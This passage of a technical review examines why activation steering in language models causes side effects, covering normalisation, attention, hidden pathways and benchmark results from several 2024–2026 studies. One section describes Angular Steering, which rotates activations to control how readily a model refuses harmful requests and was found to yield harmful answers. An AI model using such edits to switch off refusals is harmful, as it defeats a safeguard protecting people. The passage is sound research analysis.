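Normalisation connects all units, because it divides each one by a measure of the whole vector's size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square,

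√((x₁² + ... + x_d²)/d).

If four units all equal 1 and an edit raises one of them to 7, normalisation shrinks the other three from 1 to 0.28. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect for video generators, where enlarging one very large unit of a token weakens what the later blocks add to that token.

A long steering vector shrinks everything else in the activation when the result is normalised. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the old activation vector and twice as long, normalisation shrinks the old content to 45 per cent of its former size. As the strength grows without limit, the normalised vector comes to depend only on the steering vector and not on the input text. Even without normalisation, too much strength narrows the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved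 that, in a simplified model with a linear decoder, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases, until only a few tokens remain likely.

Changes in length do not explain all the damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that two steering methods behaved differently even though both restored the vector's original length. At high strength, restoring the length could do more harm than leaving the vector longer.

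#### Attention

An attention head scores each token it can attend to by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 receive 88 and 12 per cent of the attention. Adding 1 to both scores keeps that split, but adding 2 to only the second score makes it even.

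Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, apply this to steering vectors added to queries. A vector r with strength λ changes the score of token j by

λ(r · kⱼ)/√d,

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of units in it. The attention pattern stays the same only if this change is equal for all tokens, which requires r to be perpendicular to every difference between their keys. A constant shift of the query units preserves their copula and can still send attention to the wrong tokens.

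On text from ordinary benchmarks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80 per cent of a head's attention, and stronger steering more often drew attention away from them. Making the steering vector perpendicular to the main directions in which keys vary preserved benchmark performance. But removing from the vector the directions that account for as little as 20 per cent of the keys' variance eliminated most of the steering effect. The harm and the intended effect therefore share a mechanism in this setting, and repairing the dependence between units would not necessarily remove the harm while keeping the intended effect.

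### When later layers ignore an edit

Adding δ to the activations doesn't change the output of a layer with weight matrix W if Wδ = 0. For example, if the layer uses only the difference between two units, raising both by 1 has no effect. An edit that does change the next layer may still leave the network's final output the same. For instance, if a later step uses only the sign of a sum, changing the sum has no effect unless its sign changes.

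Language models also tolerate small edits whose effect is not exactly zero. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations gradually from those of one prompt to those of another and found large regions where the output hardly changed, with sharp boundaries between them. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the component of an added vector along its original direction shrank exponentially over later layers. Normalisation can contribute to this fading. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a steering vector in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than the vectors in neighbouring layers until the experimenters inserted it just after the next layer's normalisation.

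The tolerance depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activation vectors in six language models without changing their length and measured the response near the last layer. They looked for the angle at which the response passed a threshold, first along one direction and then along mixtures of two. If s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the threshold angles for the two directions alone, and a mixture passes the threshold with components x and y along them, their model is

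(x/s₁)^p + (y/s₂)^p = 1.

With p = 2, the response does not depend on any special pair of directions. Measured values of p were about 2.3 for difference-in-means directions, such as those for gender or sentiment, and about 2 for random ones, a small but systematic difference. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5 per cent further than either alone to produce the same response. Models thus appear slightly more sensitive to the directions that steering uses than to accidental mixtures of them, which does not suggest strong protection from stray changes.

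### Edits that leave the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how often edits made to study a network produce activations that the network would not produce on its own. They first proved that if natural activations fill a convex region, taking some units' values from one natural vector and the rest from another can produce a vector outside that region, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, in a disc of radius r centred on the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) can combine into (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. The theorem shows that such combinations exist but does not establish how likely they are. It also does not rule out any values for Gaussian units, which can take any combination, so resampling them can only produce combinations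 that are rare.

Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models: adding a difference of means, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions along which to swap activations between prompts. All three moved the activations farther from the natural distribution than the baseline distance between natural samples. They stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because a departure can be harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute.

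For a harmful case, they built a small circuit with four input units and three neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

A positive total means class A. Each class has two natural vectors, and the mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B vectors should move them into class A.

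| Activation vector | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

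Both edits give the intended answer, but the first works only through n₃, which is inactive on every natural vector. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. The edited h₄ is −0.5, which is outside that unit's natural range, so dependence between units is not the only cause here.

The last row, added for comparison, also shows that the circuit doesn't recognise even the mean of class A, although the mean is at Mahalanobis distance zero from the class. In class A, one of h₁ and h₂ is always 1 and the other 0, so no vector in the class equals the mean. This also weakens a check that Grant and colleagues propose. They project the edited vectors back onto the line between the two natural A vectors, find that the edit no longer works, and conclude that it depended on leaving the natural region. But both projections land on the mean of A, so the edit would fail there whether or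 not it depended on leaving that region.

The case closest to a side effect adds a context value v and a third possible answer, C. On natural vectors, C can win only if v exceeds 1.25, but with n₃ active at 0.5, it wins once v exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested the edit only at low values of v would always see the intended answer and miss the error.

To keep edits closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty on the distance between edited activations and natural vectors that carry the intended values. In a synthetic task, the distance from natural activations during training explained 73 per cent of the variance in how well the learned edits worked on new classes. This links unnatural activations to failure, but only for the target behaviour in a small classifier.

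### Detecting the harmful cases

Nobody knows which hidden pathways exist in a trained model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added their own to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold above the highest value reached on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways stayed inactive until an edit activated them. The edits were meant to change a verb from singular to plural or a pronoun from "he" to "she", or the reverse. If an edit succeeded with the pathways enabled but failed with them disabled, it had used the wrong mechanism. The benchmark covered 928 configurations and about 1.4 million edits.

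Liu and Chen then tested which measurements could distinguish these cases from other successful edits. The table gives AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance. It groups together the first three kinds of pathway, in which some neurons leave their natural range. In the last kind, the signal is spread over 128 neurons that each stay within their natural range, and only the combination of their values is unnatural.

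| Measurement | Some neurons out of range | Only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation, at the edit | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, at the edit | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Decision lost when later neurons are held in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projection onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

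Distance at the edited layer was an unreliable and often misleading guide. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The last two rows use their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which reruns the model while holding later neurons to values seen in natural runs with the same answer. The test worked well when single neurons left their range, but not reliably when only their combination was unnatural, which is the case that matters most when an edit ignores dependence between neurons.

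The same gap limits their check of unmodified models, which found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard edits relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. In tests with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of cases involving out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6 per cent of those involving only unnatural combinations. The low figure for standard edits is therefore almost no evidence about whether they rely on such combinations. The check also covers only neurons at the final token, which leaves out pathways through attention, and it examines the target decision, not unrelated abilities.

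Training an edit to produce a particular answer, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, can make hidden pathways more likely to affect the result. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways involved out-of-range neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

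### Interactions between edited neurons

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, provide evidence that neurons also respond differently to edits in models without planted pathways. Their method, DSI, adds a separate constant to each of a few neurons, here the output units of attention heads. They use a simple gradient estimate to predict how much editing each neuron should help. In Llama 3.2 (3B), on English-to-French translation, they tested neurons sampled from the 16 with the highest predicted benefit. Editing some of these neurons lowered the correct answer's score instead of raising it, and the effects did not grow in proportion to the strength of the edit. When they edited pairs of neurons from different layers, the best result required a different strength for each neuron.

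Such interactions can arise when a network multiplies values. In an example by Ernst and colleagues, a network sends a value x along two routes and multiplies the results, giving x². If x is 1, adding 1 before the routes split raises the output by 3, and adding 1 on only one route raises it by 1. Making both changes raises the output by 5, although their separate effects add up to 4.

DSI therefore repeatedly reselects the neurons and adjusts how strongly it edits each one, with the current edits in place. On 12 tasks and three models, editing 64 neurons this way gave average accuracies of 86 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and type of task. Choosing the neurons once and scaling all their edits by one factor gave 53 to 74 per cent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of accounting for interactions, because DSI also sets a separate edit strength for each neuron.

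Interaction is different from statistical dependence. Two neurons can interact because a later layer multiplies their values, even if those values are independent across texts, and strongly correlated neurons may not interact. DSI accounts for interactions that affect its target task, but its objective contains no term for unrelated abilities or for the joint distribution of activations.

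## How large are the side effects measured on benchmarks and fluency?

In published tests, losses range from less than one point on MMLU to text that repeats a single phrase. The small losses mostly come from multiple-choice tests or deliberately mild edits, and the large ones from free writing under stronger edits. Most of the tests use steering vectors, which leave the covariances between units at the edited layer unchanged, and few use methods that rescale each unit.

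### Linear-AcT and its rivals

In late 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues published the first results for Linear-AcT, which they used to try to make two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, less toxic. Each model continued 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. On Gemma, Linear-AcT cut the toxic share by a factor of 7.5, from 4.17 to 0.56 per cent, while the MMLU score fell from 53.1 to 51.3. On Llama, it cut the share by a factor of 4.3, from 5.80 to 1.35 per cent, and MMLU fell from 65.3 to 64.5. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so Gemma and Llama lost about 6 and 2 per cent of their above-chance scores, respectively.

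The measured reduction in toxicity depends on the evaluator. A language model used as a judge rated more of the text as toxic before the intervention, and by its ratings Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.2 on Gemma and 2.2 on Llama.

The table gives the factor by which each method reduced toxicity, as measured by the classifier, and the change in Wikipedia perplexity (PPL) and MMLU score.

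| Method | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: PPL | Gemma: MMLU | Llama: toxicity | Llama: PPL | Llama: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1.1× | +0.72 | −0.1 | 1.0× | +0.65 | +0.2 |
| AurA | 2.0× | +0.21 | −0.1 | 3.1× | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| ITI | 5.6× | +0.92 | −0.5 | 3.6× | +0.42 | −0.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 7.7× | +0.23 | −1.5 | 4.2× | +0.49 | −0.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 7.5× | +0.81 | −1.8 | 4.3× | +0.49 | −0.8 |

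All the perplexity changes are below 1 because, for each method with an adjustable strength, Rodríguez and colleagues chose the setting that removed the most toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. The table therefore shows how much toxicity each method can remove within that limit, but shows little about the damage at higher strengths. A rise of 0.81 on Gemma means that the steered model gave each Wikipedia token a probability about 5.5 per cent lower on (geometric) average.

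Perplexity and MMLU rank the methods differently. On Gemma, Mean-AcT barely changed perplexity but lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points, while ITI raised perplexity the most but lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points. AurA multiplies units by different factors, which changes their covariances, but its MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of the unsteered scores. Rescaling units separately therefore does not always harm the abilities MMLU tests, though AurA also removed less toxicity than the two AcT methods.

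#### Mean-AcT against Linear-AcT

The comparison between Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT is the closest to a controlled one. Both methods use the same data and fit the layers in the same order, but Mean-AcT only shifts each unit, while Linear-AcT also rescales it. If changed covariances caused much of the damage, Linear-AcT should do worse.

In the toxicity experiment, Linear-AcT scored slightly lower on MMLU than Mean-AcT, by 0.3 points on Gemma and about 0.1 on Llama. A single MMLU score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The difference between the methods is less noisy than that because both were tested on the same questions, but Rodríguez and colleagues give no spread for these scores. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with Mistral-7B, rose by 1.31 under Linear-AcT and 0.90 under Mean-AcT on Gemma, and by 0.60 and 0.68 on Llama. Mean-AcT was also not a pure mean shift here,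 because the range restriction used for removing a behaviour can change covariances.

A second experiment avoids the last problem if it edited every value, which is the default when inducing a concept. Rodríguez and colleagues steered both models towards truthfulness and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first score in the table is the share of questions on which the model preferred the one true answer. The ± values are the spread over five runs.

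| Model and method | Gain on TruthfulQA | MMLU after the edit | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Mean-AcT | 4.02 | 51.81 ± 0.12 | 1.29 |
| Gemma, Linear-AcT | 4.95 | 51.47 ± 0.27 | 1.63 |
| Llama, Mean-AcT | 7.42 | 64.83 ± 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Llama, Linear-AcT | 7.76 | 64.78 ± 0.15 | 0.57 |

On Gemma, Linear-AcT lost 0.34 points more on MMLU than the other method. This difference is about 2.6 standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations, so it may well be real. But Linear-AcT also had the larger effect on truthfulness. For each point gained on TruthfulQA, both methods lost about a third of a point on MMLU with Gemma and about 0.07 points with Llama. A somewhat stronger edit of either kind would be expected to cause the extra loss, so it is no evidence that rescaling does separate harm.

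The strength of the edit mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Rodríguez and colleagues also steered Gemma towards seven everyday concepts, generating 500 sentences at each strength. At a strength of about 1, Linear-AcT brought the concept into a median of 87 per cent of sentences across the seven concepts, with a perplexity of 8.5. Above 1, perplexity worsened quickly and the concept appeared less often.

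### SteerScope: 23 methods on two models

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a test suite that covers many more methods and abilities. They compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are further trained to follow users' requests. Four of the methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, were baselines that don't edit activations. Of the suite's 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the response expresses the chosen concept, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

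To combine the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its metric and take the average:

composite = (1/11) × the sum of (unsteered score − steered score) / range.

The sign is reversed for metrics on which lower is better, such as bias, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten per cent of the range. An average can hide a severe loss on one metric if there are small gains on others, and the ranking of the methods varied by metric.

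For most methods with an adjustable strength, the composite side effect rose as the concept became more prominent. One of the most effective methods was A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. At its best overall setting, it raised concept expression, scored from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The composite side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one.

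On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing larger side effects. To check whether this result depended on giving the eleven metrics equal weight, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8 per cent of the draws, no method beat prompting on both counts. The figure was 89 to 92 per cent when the weights fell mostly on a few metrics. Prompting is not always preferable, because A-PSR can express a concept more strongly, though with larger side effects, and a prompt has no setting for increasing its strength.

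Weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, some MMLU gains disappeared or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, so a small random disturbance would not explain those gains.

#### Results for a mean shift and for single units

SteerScope includes two methods directly relevant to coordinate-wise edits. DiffMean adds the difference between two means, and AUSteer multiplies a few selected units. Yang and colleagues published exact figures for both from a test on 50 concepts, using the same 20 instructions per concept in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The training examples were all in English. Each table cell gives the English score followed by the average for the other four languages, on a scale from 0 to 2. The random control is DiffMean with the training examples split at random.

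| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| 2B, AUSteer | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| 2B, random control | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| 9B, DiffMean | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| 9B, AUSteer | −0.01 / 0.00 | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
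| 9B, random control | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

On the smaller model, DiffMean raised concept expression in English by only 0.31 points and lowered relevance and fluency by about as much each. In the other languages, the gain stayed the same while both losses more than doubled. Most of the 13 methods that worked showed the same pattern of a stable effect with larger side effects: 11 lost more relevance outside English, and 9 lost more fluency. A vector that suits the activations on English text may push those on Korean text further from their usual values. Another possibility is that the vector brings English words into the Korean response, and the judge gives it lower scores as a result.

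AUSteer's side effects were tiny, but so was its effect on the concept, and both were close to those of the random control. This result is therefore not evidence that editing a few units is a safe way to steer. Part of the explanation may be that Yang and colleagues used the strength with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. If no strength makes the concept appear, that rule tends to select one that does little harm. They also edited only ten units, and bringing a topic into free text may be harder than changing answers to yes-or-no questions, which is what Feng and colleagues did.

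The result loosely bounds the damage from editing so few units. The chosen strength on the smaller model was 15, which under Feng and colleagues' formula multiplies a unit by 16 if it was higher on every good example and by −14 if it was lower on every one. Multiplying by −14 reverses the unit's dependence on all the others, yet the English responses lost almost no fluency. The model can apparently tolerate a drastic change to the dependence of a handful of units, at least the ones AUSteer selected.

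#### Steering vectors with the same covariances but different losses

Several other methods in SteerScope also add a constant vector and differ only in how they find it. PCA uses the direction in which activations on concept text vary most. LAT does the same for differences between pairs of examples, and SSV trains the vector to make the desired responses more likely. The table gives their English results on the smaller model.

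| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| PCA | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| LAT | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| SSV | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

LAT reduced fluency almost twice as much as DiffMean and had a smaller effect, while SSV had three times the effect of PCA with the same loss of fluency. None of these edits changes the covariances or the copula at the edited layer, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as the direction or length of the vector.

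SteerScope does not include Linear-AcT, AurA or LinEAS, so it does not measure what happens when an edit rescales every unit in a layer.

### Fluency and the trouble with perplexity

A later study of fluency, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), compared Linear-AcT with CAA, ITI, prompting and light fine-tuning. The team included several of Linear-AcT's developers. They tested four small and medium-sized models from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The main task was to bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, into responses to vague requests like "Tell a story". They generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept, and a language model judged each text.

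When steering introduced the concept into the base models' texts, the texts became much less fluent and relevant, largely because they were repetitive. With carrots as the concept, Linear-AcT made SmolLM3-3B repeatedly write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced introducing the concept with keeping the text fluent and relevant. This ranking does not isolate the effect of rescaling, because Macocco and colleagues applied Linear-AcT to all normalisation layers and the other two methods to the outputs of the attention layers.

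The instruction-tuned models wrote almost as fluently with steering as without it, but their text mostly left out the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at introducing a concept, but all three steering methods were better than both at reducing toxicity. The advantage of prompting in SteerScope may therefore not extend to removing a behaviour, which SteerScope did not test.

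#### Why repetitive text has low perplexity

Many earlier studies used the perplexity of generated text to check for loss of fluency, but Macocco and colleagues found no relation between perplexity and judged fluency. They averaged both measures over the texts for each of 48 combinations (eight models, each unsteered or steered with one of five methods), and the rank correlation was 0.

| Generated text | Perplexity |
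|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about the population of London | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The worst text has the best score, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Suppose that a phrase has four tokens and that each has a probability of 1/50 the first time. On its own, the phrase has a perplexity of 50. If the text repeats it five more times and each repeated token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text is

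exp((4 × 3.91 + 20 × 0.105) / 24) ≈ 2.1.

The last text in the table is a correct sentence, but its perplexity is high because it is short and puts a word in an unusual place. Fine-tuned models often wrote in a rich style, which also raised the perplexity of their text, although the judge found it fluent.

This objection does not apply to the Wikipedia test, in which the steered model is scored on human text and cannot lower its score by repeating itself. But the model never continues from its own output in that test, so the test cannot detect the loops that arise when it does. The correlation of 0 also combines results from very different models and methods. Perplexity could still correlate with fluency in a single model as the strength of one edit increases.

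The best easily computed substitute for the judge was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The repeated carrot phrase has 3 different words among 18, a ratio of 0.17. The measure works because these edits fail mainly by causing repetition. It would not detect some other failures, since a string of unrelated words with no repeats has a ratio of 1. The ratio also depends on length, and shorter texts tend to have higher ratios.

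These results rely on the judge's ratings. To test the judge, Macocco and colleagues rated texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency score matched the judge's for 1,004 of 1,188 texts. Agreement on relevance was weaker, partly because the judge gave full marks to texts that only restated the request.

### Studies that report little loss

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested the general knowledge of six chat models under steering. They added a CAA vector at one layer, with a strength of 1.5 times the difference in means, to steer towards and away from three behaviours, such as a preference for immediate rewards. They used MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, and concluded that performance was virtually unchanged, with the largest change for each model typically below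 5 per cent. The table compares the unsteered score with the range over the six steered settings.

| Model | MMLU unsteered | MMLU steered | TriviaQA unsteered | TriviaQA steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6–33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1–56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3–46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5–67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9–58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0–78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
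| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1–81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Llama 2 lost 3.6 to 8.5 points on MMLU in every setting, whether the edit steered towards a behaviour or away from it. The largest Qwen model lost 1.3 to 1.6 points in every setting, about as much as Gemma-2-2B lost under Linear-AcT.

Some of the stable scores are also suspicious. Gemma's MMLU score stayed at 22.0, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it could not have revealed a loss of knowledge. The TriviaQA scores of all four Qwen models stayed the same to the first decimal under six different edits. An edit that moves MMLU by several points should change at least a few open answers, so this test probably did not register the edits. Without steering, the 7B Qwen model scored 20 points lower on MMLU than the 3B model, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Steering raised its score by up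 to 12.3 points, but this may reflect better formatting rather than more knowledge.

#### Rotating activations instead of shifting them

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, also report that the model mostly kept its abilities. Their method rotates the activation vector within a plane to a chosen angle. One axis of the plane is the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so the angle controls how readily the model refuses. Each new value depends on the projection of the whole vector onto the plane, so the edit is not coordinate-wise.

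Vu and Nguyen steered six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to 36 angles around the circle, and at each angle ran six benchmarks, including MMLU, shortened to 100 questions each. Scores stayed close to the unsteered ones, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. If the 100 questions were a random sample, a score of 60 per cent would have a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to rule out a collapse, but losses like those of Linear-AcT could easily go undetected.

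Two features of the method also limit how much it changes activations on such questions. The version tested on the benchmarks edits an activation only if it points towards refusal, and activations on harmless requests tend to point the other way. The rotation also changes only the part of an activation that lies in one fixed plane, which covers two of the thousands of dimensions.

The importance of the second feature is clear from a comparison that Vu and Nguyen made. They repeated the test with a different plane for each activation, the one that contains both the activation h and the refusal direction d. Scores now dropped sharply at most angles but returned to normal near 90 degrees. Vu and Nguyen blame interference from other features in this plane. The geometry gives a simpler explanation. Since h lies entirely in the plane, the rotation replaces all of it:

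h′ = |h| (cos θ · d + sin θ · u),

where θ is the target angle and u is the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to d. At θ = 0 the result is |h|d, which contains nothing about the input except the length of h. At θ = 90° the vector loses only its component along d and keeps the rest. Benchmark scores followed the amount of information that survived the edit.

Vu and Nguyen's results confirm that lower perplexity need not mean better text. They used the unsteered model to score the steered model's output. For Llama-3.2-3B, average perplexity was 15.0 without steering, 8.8 with the fixed plane and 3.7 with the plane that changes with each activation. They report that the changing plane often produced gibberish. They attribute the low perplexity under the fixed plane to harmful answers, to which the model assigns a higher probability than refusals.

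### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in measured side effects comes from the strength of the edit, since the same method can look harmless at one strength and destructive at another. The studies chose the strength by a limit on perplexity, by the best combined score, or as a fixed multiple of the difference in means. A small side effect is informative only when compared with the size of the intended effect, as AUSteer shows.

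The effect of a given edit strength depends on the type of model. Macocco and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models stayed fluent and did not respond to the edit. Yang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, and these lost fluency. The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths per method and reported the one with the best combined score. For the methods that worked, that strength was high enough to bring out the concept.

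The effect of the layer is hard to separate from the effect of the model. Yang and colleagues made most of their edits at layer 20 in both Gemma models, which is 77 per cent of the way through the smaller model and 48 per cent of the way through the larger one. DiffMean reduced fluency less in the larger model (by 0.14 points against 0.26) but reduced relevance more (by 0.38 against 0.27). Either difference could be due to model size or to the number of layers left after the edit.

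Finally, an edit can leave multiple-choice answers intact and still make generated text worse. A disturbance affects an MMLU answer only if it changes which letter scores highest. When the model writes, however, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single bad token can start a loop. If every token had a 1 per cent chance of starting one, 63 per cent of 100-token texts would contain a loop. The same method can therefore lose only 1.8 points on MMLU and also produce endless sentences about carrots. The two results also came from different tasks. The MMLU loss came from reducing toxicity, which moves the activations towards those on ordinary harmless text. The carrot sentences came from bringing in a concept, which moves the activations towards those on text about a single topic, whatever the user asked for.

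## Are the side effects caused by ignored dependence or by something else?

Most of the measured side effects come from adding a constant vector, which doesn't change the dependence between units at the edited layer, so a change in that dependence cannot explain them. For mild steering, the best-supported explanation is that the added vector overlaps with the network's representations of other behaviours. Larger losses also depend on how far the edit moves tokens that needed no correction. Ablation experiments, which replace parts of a network's activations, suggest that unnatural combinations of values can also do harm, but these experiments change several things at once.

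### Four explanations and their predictions

An edit could harm an unrelated ability because its direction overlaps with features that the ability uses, because it is too large, or because it changes tokens that needed no correction. It could also disturb the way units vary together.

Ignoring dependence could cause side effects in two ways. An edit can change the dependence itself, for example by rescaling one of two units that normally cancel each other out. It can also leave the dependence unchanged but move the units to a combination of values that the dependence makes rare, such as when two strongly correlated units shift in opposite directions. Shifting the units' means can only have the second effect.

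| Explanation | Effect of a random vector of the same length | What should reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with other features | little harm | removing the overlapping part of the vector |
| Edit too large | about as much harm | a shorter vector |
| Wrong tokens | no clear prediction | leaving those tokens alone |
| Changed dependence | none at the edited layer | restoring the covariances or the copula |
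| Rare combination of values | often more harm | moving along directions in which activations naturally vary |

The last prediction follows from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift relative to how much activations naturally vary in that direction. A random vector has a component along every axis, including those along which activations hardly vary, so its Mahalanobis distance should be larger than that of a steering vector of the same length.

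Several of these causes can operate at once, and comparing complete steering methods rarely shows which ones are responsible. For example, Linear-AcT lost slightly more on MMLU than Mean-AcT, but it also had a stronger effect on its target.

### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues studied side effects across 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the steering vectors that each reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 respectively. For each vector, the model answered 96 prompts at five strengths, from negative to positive, with four responses at each strength. A language model then rated every response on all the behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

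For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of behaviour j against the strength of vector i. The entry M_ij of the cross-effect matrix is the average slope over all prompts. Multiplying M_ij by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in the rating.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of pairs had a significant effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative, the tendency to make suggestions nobody asked for, by 1.09 points.

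Many of these effects follow one pattern, which runs from elaborate answers, with examples and unrequested advice, to terse ones. If each vector i has a number aᵢ and each behaviour j a number bⱼ, the products aᵢbⱼ can account for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Overlapping rating scales do not fully explain this, because the strongest pattern in the ratings of unsteered text accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent of their variance. Differences in response length explained at most 19 per cent of the measured effects. Many of the side effects are therefore changes in style, which may or may not be harmful.

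Random vectors at 7.5 times the usual strength changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant effect. This is evidence against the side effects being caused by the vector's length alone or by rare combinations of activation values. However, the control covered only six cells of the matrix and used one random seed.

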